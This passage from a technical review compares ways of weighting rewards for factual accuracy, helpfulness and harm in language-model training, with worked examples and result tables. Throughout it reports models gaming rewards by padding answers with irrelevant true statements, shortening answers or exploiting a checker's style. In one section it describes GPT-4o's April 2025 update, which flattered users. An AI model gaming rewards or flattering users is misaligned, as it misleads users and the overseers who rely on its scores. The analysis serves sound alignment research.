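Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of each quality in an experiment with the original HelpSteer data. They used SteerLM, a form of supervised fine-tuning that attaches quality scores to every training answer. The model learns to write answers that match the attached scores, and a developer then requests the highest scores for helpfulness, correctness and the other qualities. SteerLM assigns no numerical weights to the qualities, but the team could leave out one quality at a time and retrain Llama 2 70B.

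| Label removed | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.561 | 7.54 |
| Helpfulness | 0.575 | 7.17 |
| Correctness | 0.547 | 6.92 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 7.13 |
| Complexity | 0.537 | 7.12 |
| Verbosity | 0.522 | 7.07 |

Removing the helpfulness label raised the TruthfulQA score, and the team concludes that training only for helpfulness could make a model less correct. That conclusion is doubtful because removing the verbosity label, which has no obvious connection with truth, lowered the score almost three times as much as removing the correctness label did. Differences of one or two percentage points could easily be side effects or variation between training runs.

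Removing the correctness label reduced the MT-Bench score more than removing any other label, including helpfulness. At least in this experiment, asking for correct answers also made them more useful.

### Equal averages and learned gates

The simplest alternative to a search is to give every score the same weight. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate answers on four aspects, whose average can serve as an overall score:

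$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\text{instruction-following} + \text{truthfulness} + \text{honesty} + \text{helpfulness})$$

Honesty here means that the answer's expressed confidence matches the model's knowledge. Two of the four aspects therefore concern truth, which gives truth half the nominal weight. This share depends on the choice of aspects, and splitting helpfulness into two ratings would reduce it to two-fifths.

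An equally weighted average assumes that one point is worth the same on every scale. It also depends on how well the judge detects errors, because if the judge misses most of them, the truthfulness score varies little and has a small effective weight. HelpSteer avoided GPT-4 labels partly on the grounds that the model's biases as a judge were too poorly understood.

A fixed average also gives truth the same weight in a short story as in a question about drug doses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate scores, and a small network called a gate reads the prompt and decides how much each one counts:

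$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - b_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big], \qquad g_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(x) = 1$$

Here r_i is one of the scores, g_i(x) is its weight for prompt x, and b_i corrects for the tendency of long answers to score well. The gate might give correctness a weight of 0.5 for the question about drug doses and 0.05 for the story. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so all candidate answers to that prompt are scored with the same weights. A developer can inspect these weights.

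The method assumes that the prompt shows which qualities matter and that people's preferences show how much each matters. The gate is trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, so it can learn their biases. If people tend to prefer confident medical answers even when those answers are wrong, the gate will learn to give correctness too little weight on medical prompts.

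In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM scored 90.8% on RewardBench, and their own 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.8%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not show how much the gate contributed.

### Setting a limit

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can state how much of a fault is acceptable. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Safe RLHF*, which trains one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harm, c. A positive c means that an answer is harmful. Training maximizes helpfulness while keeping the harm score at or below zero. Leaving out the KL penalty, it solves

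$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]$$

Training adjusts the multiplier λ, which is the weight on the harm score c. It raises λ while the average harm score is above zero and lowers it while the average is below zero. The reward is still a weighted sum, r − λc, but the developer chooses the limit on average harm instead of the weight. For truth, c could be the share of unsupported claims minus the share the developer will accept.

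The approach assumes that the developer knows what level is acceptable and that the scoring model sets its zero point correctly. It also stops reducing harm once the model's average harm score meets the limit. Li and colleagues found this when applying Safe RLHF to Mistral-7B. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average harm score was −1.78, which already met the limit, even though about 31% of its answers were harmful. Training raised its helpfulness score from 2.3 to 5.0 but left the share of harmless answers almost unchanged, at 68.4%.

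Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier shrank quickly because the model already satisfied the constraint. A limit on an average lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. Similarly, a limit on the average rate of false claims could permit some answers that are mostly false, as long as others contain no errors. Stricter limits or a separate limit on the worst answers would address this but make the model less helpful.

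Limits also require scores to be comparable across prompts, and ranking tests such as RewardBench do not check this. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave their ranking unchanged but could push all of them over a limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. One learned only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while the other also learned each prompt's average rating. The first ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when the researchers used each version to keep the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers kept by the first had an average human rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

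### Balancing the gradients

Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that goal fastest. Training on a weighted sum of rewards follows the weighted sum of these gradients. When the gradients conflict, a training step can improve one goal and worsen another.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the weights again at every step. Given gradients g_1, …, g_m, it finds the mixture with the smallest length:

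$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Unless the minimum is zero, a small step in this direction improves every goal. When every weight is positive, as is usual, all goals improve by the same amount. Training stops when no direction improves all of them, a condition called Pareto stationarity.

Li and colleagues argue that equal improvement is wasteful when one goal is nearly complete and another has far to go. Their method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p and then solves the same problem:

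$$g_i^N = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}$$

The improvement in each goal is then proportional to the length of its original gradient raised to the power p. Suppose the truth gradient has length 1, the helpfulness gradient has length 3, and the angle between them is 120 degrees.

| Method | Weights on the two gradients, truth : helpfulness | Improvement, truth : helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1 : 1 | −1 : 15 |
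| MGDA | 4.2 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 2.1 : 1 | 1 : 9 |

An equal-weight sum makes the model less truthful in this example, while the other methods improve both goals. GAPO favors helpfulness because it treats a long gradient as a sign that the goal can still improve. That assumption can fail because measuring a reward in smaller units also lengthens its gradient. The choice of units affects the direction of the step when p = 2 but not when p = 1.

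In the Mistral-7B experiments, GAPO with p = 1 reached a helpfulness score of 7.5 with 83.8% harmless answers, while MGDA reached 7.3 and 79.6%. These scores come from the same reward models used in training, although GPT-4o also judged GAPO's answers favorably. The experiments did not include a reward for truth.

The developer does not specify how much each goal matters in either method. Many different models can be Pareto stationary, and the starting point and path of training determine which one results. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second version that adds the normalized gradients using weights chosen by the developer. It beat an ordinary weighted sum of rewards in most cases with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

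Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, tested a related method on faithfulness. They used a separate DPO loss for each goal, with developer-chosen weights w_i, and combined the gradients of these losses into a weighted sum g_0. The method then adds a correction to reduce conflict:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde{g}}{\|\tilde{g}\|}, \qquad \tilde{g} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

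An optimization similar to MGDA's supplies the weights p_i. The factor c, which is below 1, limits the size of the correction. Taking the minimum of p_i and the developer's weight prevents the correction from giving a goal more weight than the developer did. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the optimization proposes 0.1 and 0.9, the correction uses 0.1 and 0.2.

The team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts, with separate goals for overall quality and faithfulness to the post. Across a range of weights, the method gave better combinations of quality and faithfulness than an ordinary weighted loss, according to two judge models. The advantage was largest when the weights were very uneven. The method still requires choosing weights. Chen and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions, training settles at a point where the gradient of the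 ordinary weighted loss is also zero. The correction affects how training gets there and which of several such points it reaches.

### A penalty that grows with the task score

All of these methods add rewards or gradients, even when the weights change. A gate can also make the weight on one score depend on another score for the same answer. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such a gate to train a medical model at the Chinese company Baichuan.

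Their task score comes from a rubric whose items have weights between −10 and 10. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each item, and a formula rescales the total to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for mentioning warning signs and 2 for a clear summary, and deducts 5 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. Totals can then range from −5 to 10. An answer that mentions the warning signs, lacks a summary and avoids the drug error totals 8 points, which the formula converts to (8 + 5)/15, or 0.87.

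Training on the rubric alone encouraged the model to add rarer clinical details, which raised the risk of hallucination. The usual remedy is a fixed penalty:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\, \frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Dou and colleagues describe two kinds of reward hacking that this encourages. A model can lower its error rate by adding true but unimportant statements, so that two false claims out of 10 become two out of 20. It can also become overly conservative, writing short answers that carry little risk of error but omit useful advice.

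Their gated reward mainly addresses the second problem:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\, F, \qquad \lambda(R_{\text{task}}) = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

F is the weighted share of claims that a fact-checker refutes or cannot confirm, and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is close to zero for answers with a task score below 0.75 and close to full strength above 0.95. Making a weak answer more useful therefore raises its reward more than making it more accurate, and the reverse is true for a strong answer.

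A detailed answer might have a task score of 0.70 with 20% unsupported claims, and a cautious one 0.60 with 5%. With a fixed penalty and α = 1, the cautious answer gets the higher reward, 0.55 to 0.50. With the gate, neither answer is penalized and the detailed one gets the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.60, so the model has no incentive to switch to short answers before it can do the task well.

But the gate creates another incentive. The table shows the total reward as the task score rises while the share of unsupported claims stays fixed.

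| Task score | Gate λ | Fixed penalty, 20% unsupported | Gated, 20% unsupported | Gated, 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If 20% of an answer's claims are unsupported, raising its task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers its reward, because the penalty grows faster than the task score. This happens near the middle of the gate whenever F, the share of unsupported claims, exceeds 8%. Training could lead a model to make fewer errors, as intended, or to keep its task score just below the range where the penalty takes effect. A fixed penalty would avoid this drop in reward, and a more gradual gate would reduce it.

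Dou and colleagues group claims that mean the same thing and count each group once to prevent dilution. They also weight each claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, intending this to measure its importance. These steps probably protect better against repetition than against irrelevance, because a trivial fact in a sentence of its own matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it can still receive a high weight and dilute the errors.

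The fact-checker refuted 4.7% of the claims made by the model without factuality training and could not settle another 3.6%. With the training, those rates fell to 2.5% and 2.1%. The score on HealthBench, a test that grades health answers against rubrics, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucination by about as much as the new method but greatly lowered the HealthBench score.

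That comparison changed both the gate and the claim weighting, so it does not isolate the gate's effect. The claim extractor used in training found about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found. The training system also reused stored verdicts for similar claims, so it could treat two different drug doses as the same. For the final test, the team used GPT-5 to extract the claims and checked them with fresh searches.

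### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a reward can weaken the influence of existing ones. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case, in which an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

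The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect.

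This can happen without anyone lowering the original weight. Suppose the main reward scores sycophantic answers 0.3 points lower than candid ones on average, and the new reward scores them 0.5 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of w, the total difference is −0.3 + 0.5w. The combined reward is therefore higher on average for candid answers when w is below 0.6 and for sycophantic answers when w is above 0.6.

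OpenAI did not publish its reward terms or their weights, so outsiders cannot check this explanation or separate the effect of the user ratings from the effects of the other changes. The explanation is consistent with evidence that people can give higher ratings to responses that agree with them.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small-scale tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and the user tests were poorly suited to finding the problem because they relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged.

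## Raising the weight on factual accuracy in long answers

Giving factual accuracy more weight can lead a model to correct its errors or leave them out, but it can also lead it to write much shorter answers or add true statements that nobody asked for. The other terms in the reward largely determine which of these happens.

### Three rewards for one answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues ran an early test of separate weights in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). They had a small model, T5-large, answer ambiguous questions from supplied passages. Crowdworkers marked the faults in its answers, and the team trained three reward models on those marks. The relevance model scored each clause for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The factual accuracy model scored each sentence for facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support. The completeness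 model scored the whole answer. The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

The team then changed only the relevance weight.

| Relevance weight | Clauses judged relevant | Sentences with no factual error found | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Halving the relevance weight raised factual accuracy by 10 percentage points, even though the accuracy weight stayed at 0.5. Answers also became 46% longer. With less pressure to answer directly, the model copied more text from the passages, and copied text is rarely wrong. In terms of the covariance rule, relevance and accuracy covaried negatively.

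Removing a reward had larger effects. Without the accuracy reward, 64.0% of sentences were free of detected errors, compared with 82.5% with all three rewards and 73.5% before reinforcement learning. The model answered questions directly, ignored the passages and made up more. Without the relevance reward, its answers grew by 76% as it copied long stretches of the passages.

The scores come from the same reward models that guided the training, and the accuracy model matched human labels only 77.8% of the time. Human annotators checked answers to 200 test questions under the default weights. They found fewer factual errors than in answers from ordinary RLHF, and they preferred the new model's answers overall 30.5% of the time and the RLHF model's 24.5% of the time. For the other weights, the team inspected 30 examples, and 24 fitted the pattern in the table.

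### True facts that do not answer the question

Without passages to copy from, a model has to rely on what it already knows. Chen and colleagues at Meta studied this case with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

As before, F of an answer's T claims are supported, and W indicates a win over the starting model's answer. A malformed answer gets −1. The team first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 prompts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. Win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

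| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut the share of unsupported claims from 55.0% to 30.3%. The answers also contained more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims. A developer who looked only at these factual measures would have chosen this version, although its win rate against the original model fell to 36.9%.

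The answers had filled up with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In the early run, for example, the model answered a question about Leon Wildes with facts about immigration law. Such statements are easy to get right. If an answer has 6 supported claims out of 10, F/(T+1) is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten true generalities raises this to 16/21, or 0.76, even though the four unsupported claims are still there.

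Adding the relevance reward with μ = 0.1 and no detail reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. This weight is small enough that heavy padding could still increase the total reward. In the example, adding two true generalities gains 0.07, which is less than the reward lost by losing the comparison, but adding ten gains 0.22, which is more. The improvement despite this suggests that padding builds up gradually in training, so a modest penalty can stop it early.

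With λ = 0.1, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the original, and the win rate dropped below 50% again. Doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward at this setting, the same as a 7-point gain in precision, but only 0.007 at λ = 0.01. Surprisingly, adding a term this small to precision alone lowered the win rate by 6.6 points. The paper gives one figure for each setting, so part of that difference may be variation between training runs.

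Part of the gain in accuracy came from the initial fine-tuning, which raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised both.

Chen and colleagues also trained a DPO model from the same fine-tuned starting point. It reached 67.8% precision, close to the 68.1% of the main GRPO model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The DPO pairs differed in precision and matched in length, but were not tested for relevance, so the fairer comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. About two-thirds of the win-rate gap between DPO and the main GRPO model therefore appears when the relevance reward is added, and the change of algorithm accounts for the rest.

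### When answers become shorter

A model can also avoid errors by writing less. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, cutting answers from ten claims to two lowers the share of answers containing a hallucination from 65% to 19%, although the model is no more reliable about any single claim.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from Meta. The researchers trained models to read a post and a moderation policy, explain their reasoning and decide whether the post broke the rules. When the reward depended on the final decision, with no KL penalty to limit the change, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, a failure the paper calls length collapse.

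Automatic checks found fewer errors about the policy as the explanations got shorter. Liu and colleagues conclude that errors fell largely because the explanations contained fewer statements, and that the explanations were no better grounded in the policy. Fine-tuning the model on examples first kept its reasoning orderly, but reinforcement learning then led it to invent more justifications for the correct decision.

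Their remedy was a reward with four equally weighted terms: a correct decision, the required format, a length within a target range, and reasoning that met a written rubric. With only the first two terms, the moderation F1 score was 0.49 for Qwen3-8B and 0.47 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding the length term left Qwen3-8B at 0.49 but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.54. With all four terms, the scores were 0.61 and 0.60. These scores measure moderation decisions, so they do not show how far the remedy reduced false statements in the explanations.

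A reward can also count important claims more heavily, which encourages the model to keep them. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained split its own answers into statements, check each statement against Wikipedia and rate how informative the statement was from 1 to 5. True statements earned a reward and false or unverifiable ones a penalty, both scaled by informativeness. A second term rewarded informative sentences directly.

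This did not always preserve detail. For Qwen2.5-7B, average factual precision over three datasets rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and the model answered 59% of biography requests, down from 73%. Llama-3.1-8B did better on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The average number of correct facts in its answers rose from 4.6 to 6.2, while the number of incorrect facts fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

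### Rewarding the information a question calls for

A count of supported claims treats central and trivial facts alike, so Wang and colleagues, in *From Refuse to Richness*, replaced it with their checklist-based coverage score. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, varying only the reward.

The reward combined up to three scores: G, the all-or-nothing grounding score; C, coverage; and W, the judge's comparison with the original model's answer. One version used the formula from Chen and colleagues, replacing precision with G and setting both λ and μ to 0.1. The table shows the share of fully grounded answers and the average coverage on four factual tests. The last column for each model shows its win rate in creative writing against a fixed third model.

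| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: creative | DeepSeek: grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 20.8% | 20.6% | 0.364 | 4.6% |
| G | 41.2% | 0.334 | 10.8% | 51.2% | 0.163 | 1.6% |
| G + detail + W | 30.8% | 0.418 | 20.6% | 49.6% | 0.223 | 2.4% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 0.480 | 18.0% | 49.9% | 0.457 | 2.8% |
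| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 27.3% | 0.499 | 29.2% | 38.2% | 0.461 | 5.8% |
| C | 9.7% | 0.546 | 37.6% | 14.9% | 0.528 | 5.6% |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully grounded answers but reduced coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage, lowered grounding, and increased the average number of factual sentences from 16 to 36. The three-part mix improved both grounding and coverage for both models.

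The average exaggerates Qwen's loss of coverage. About 70% of the drop under the grounding reward comes from biographies written without reference text. Without them, average coverage falls only from 0.48 to 0.43. On these biographies, the original Qwen model scored 0.39 for coverage, while all five trained versions scored below 0.05, including the one trained on coverage alone. The original DeepSeek model scored about 0.05 on the same test, so Qwen's starting figure may be unreliable.

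The trade-off is clearer on FACTS Grounding, which tests how models answer from supplied documents. Rewarding grounding alone raised Qwen's share of fully grounded answers from 44% to 81%, but cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and halved the number of factual sentences. With the three-part mix, 58% of answers were fully grounded and coverage was 0.75, both better than the original model. In early DeepSeek runs with the grounding reward, answers became drastically shorter within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers to every version of the reward.

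An all-or-nothing grounding score is zero whether an answer has one unsupported sentence or ten. Under GRPO, the grounding term has no effect on a prompt if all eight sampled answers contain an unsupported sentence. The coverage term in the mixed rewards can still separate those answers. An answer with full coverage and one unsupported sentence scores at least 0.4 under the three-part mix, but would score zero if coverage were multiplied by grounding.

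The best mix differed between the models. For DeepSeek, equal weights on grounding and coverage gave almost as many fully grounded answers as grounding alone (49.9% against 51.2%), with nearly three times the coverage. The three-part mix scored about 12 points lower on grounding, and DeepSeek's creative writing result rose only slightly, from 4.6% before training to 5.8%, whereas Qwen's rose from 20.8% to 29.2%.

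On creative-writing prompts, where factual grounding hardly matters, training on grounding alone roughly halved Qwen's win rate and cut DeepSeek's by two-thirds. Coverage training raised win rates, possibly because the model learned to include everything a prompt asked for. But it also made factual answers much longer, so a judge's preference for length could explain part of the increase.

### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

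A checklist written by a stronger model can include facts outside the knowledge of the model in training, which may encourage guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this at Baidu by building each checklist from the starting model's own answers. They sampled eight answers to every question, extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia and put the supported ones on the checklist. They also trained a small truth model on the supported and refuted claims, so that reinforcement learning needed no searches.

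The reward has three factual terms whose weights sum to 1. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, counting only the checklist facts that the answer addresses. The truth term is the truth model's average score for all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms cover general quality, length and format.

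The table lists six versions of Qwen2.5-14B in order of truth weight. LongWiki and Factory are tests of long factual answers, and win rates are against the starting model.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truth | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.5% | 0.661 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4% | 0.678 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 49.0% | 0.695 | 79.3% |
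| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 51.2% | 0.692 | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 55.2% | 0.681 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9% | 0.434 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4% | 0.369 | 15.3% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, raising the truth weight from 0 to 1/2 added 13 points of precision on LongWiki and left recall almost unchanged. Recall fell sharply only when its own weight reached zero, though the paper describes a steady loss as the truth weight rises. The win rate on Factory declined earlier, so the judge evidently penalized something in the more accurate answers that recall doesn't measure.

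The high win rates were measured against a weak baseline, a pretrained model prompted with ten examples. But a separate experiment that started from a fine-tuned model supports the same conclusion. Training that model with GRPO on factual precision alone gave a win rate of 29.6% on LongFact, another set of long-answer questions. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3%, and the checklist method reached 79.3%.

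Like any reweighting, the method cannot teach the model new facts. The checklist can include only facts that appeared in at least one of the eight sampled answers, so it may omit the one the user most needs.

### Counting irrelevant facts against an answer

Checklist rewards can make answers more complete but also bloated. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with an ordinary checklist reward. Coverage rose quickly and then levelled off, while the answers grew longer and less accurate. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

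The team changed the definition of precision so that a sentence counts only if it is both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to checklist items. Each item has one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences repeating the same warning get a third of a point each. The model then sets a threshold for how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and checklist recall. With equal weights, this is the F1 formula VeriScore uses.

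Padding now lowers the reward. If 6 of an answer's 10 sentences are correct and necessary, its precision is 0.6, and if its recall is also 0.6, the reward is 0.6. Adding 10 true but irrelevant sentences halves precision to 0.3 and cuts the reward to 0.4.

The harmonic mean also shifts weight toward whichever score is lower. When precision is 0.3 and recall is 0.6, a small gain in precision raises the reward four times as much as an equal gain in recall. The harmonic mean never falls when one score rises and the other stays the same, whereas the reward with Baichuan-M3's gate can fall.

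The new reward kept coverage about the same and made answers 2.6 times shorter than those from the ordinary checklist reward. The win rate against the original model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical test set and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose coverage-only reward improved the win rate in creative writing. The results probably differ because a judge can object to false and needless statements in a long, inaccurate medical answer, while a story contains few factual claims.

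### All-or-nothing rewards

Another way to stop padding is to give no partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a binary retrieval-augmented reward. It is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

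Adding true generalities to an answer with errors raises its precision but leaves its binary reward at 0 until the model removes every error.

The table compares several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that retrieved documents did not support, averaged over two sets of long answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use language-model judges to rate general helpfulness.

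| Training | Hallucination rate by claim | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9% | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO on factual precision | 53.4% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| GRPO, judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The binary reward reduced hallucination slightly more than VeriScore did and preserved helpfulness much better. For Qwen3-4B, the binary reward lowered the hallucination rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore lowered it to 46.9%. With the binary reward, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0. Training on a judge's overall rating increased hallucination in both models. Correcting a factual error in an answer raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale.

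In biographies, the Qwen3-8B model trained with the binary reward wrote 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The shorter biographies therefore reflected better selection, since the model removed about three-quarters of its unsupported claims and almost none of the correct ones.

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that graded scores invite reward hacking, since a model can collect partial credit through changes in style or by adding safe statements. They tested three alternatives on the way from VeriScore to their own reward, and each made answers less helpful:

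- A version of VeriScore that gave 1 for a score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise remained sensitive to writing style.
- A score for the share of claims that no document contradicted led the model to add true but less relevant statements.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker, reading the whole answer, led the model to exploit the checker's taste for certain styles.

A yes-or-no score was therefore not enough by itself. The checker also had to judge the whole answer and fail it for any contradiction.

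The exponential formula helps explain why this reward can preserve detail. As in Dymetman's filtered model, passing answers keep their original odds relative to one another, so the reward doesn't favor a short passing answer over a long one. But long answers pass less often. Suppose half of a model's answers have 20 claims and half have 5, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting a document. After filtering, the long answers' share falls from 50% to 32%. With a 20% chance of error, it falls to about 3%. The reward should therefore shorten answers most on subjects where the model makes the most errors.

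Real training can shorten answers too much. In one test, a KL coefficient of 0.001 produced brief, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The binary reward has no term for coverage or relevance, so the KL penalty has to preserve both. An answer that says "I don't know" also earns the full reward, which matters most for short factual questions.

The comparison with VeriScore has two weaknesses. First, the competing reward used only VeriScore, although Chen and colleagues at Meta had already found that such a reward also needs a relevance term. Nobody has compared the binary reward directly with a version that includes one. Second, the team had a rule to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the published VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule evidently protected that model less well.

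A contradiction test is also lenient, because a false claim passes if the retrieved documents do not mention the subject. The final evaluation was stricter because it counted unsupported claims as hallucinations, so the lenient test alone does not explain the improvement.

This leniency may explain why the binary reward preserved helpfulness while Wang and colleagues' grounding score, which is also all-or-nothing, reduced it. Their judge failed an answer if any factual sentence lacked clear support. A true statement missing from the reference text could therefore fail an answer, so the safest way to pass was to say very little. Differences in the KL penalty and the stopping rule could also have contributed.

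### Automatic checkers and small models

Nearly all of these figures depend on language models that extract claims, check them or compare answers. Wang and colleagues report results from two judge models separately, and the two sets of results sometimes move in opposite directions. On biographies written from reference text, the grounding reward lowered Qwen's coverage from 0.82 to 0.68 when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. When GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, judged the same answers, coverage rose from 0.36 to 0.53.

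Chen and colleagues at Meta used different models to check facts in training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that their model only learned to satisfy one checker. Both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure, so errors that the procedure overlooks could go undetected in both stages. The team did no human fact-checking because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. Among the experiments that changed the weights, only Wu and colleagues' had people check facts, and those checks covered answers produced with the default weights and based on supplied passages.

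The models were also small by current standards. Most had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest, in a follow-up by Li and colleagues, had 32 billion. A model that knows more makes fewer errors per claim, so the filtering calculation suggests it would lose less detail under the same truth reward. The direction of these results is therefore more likely than the best weights to carry over to larger models.

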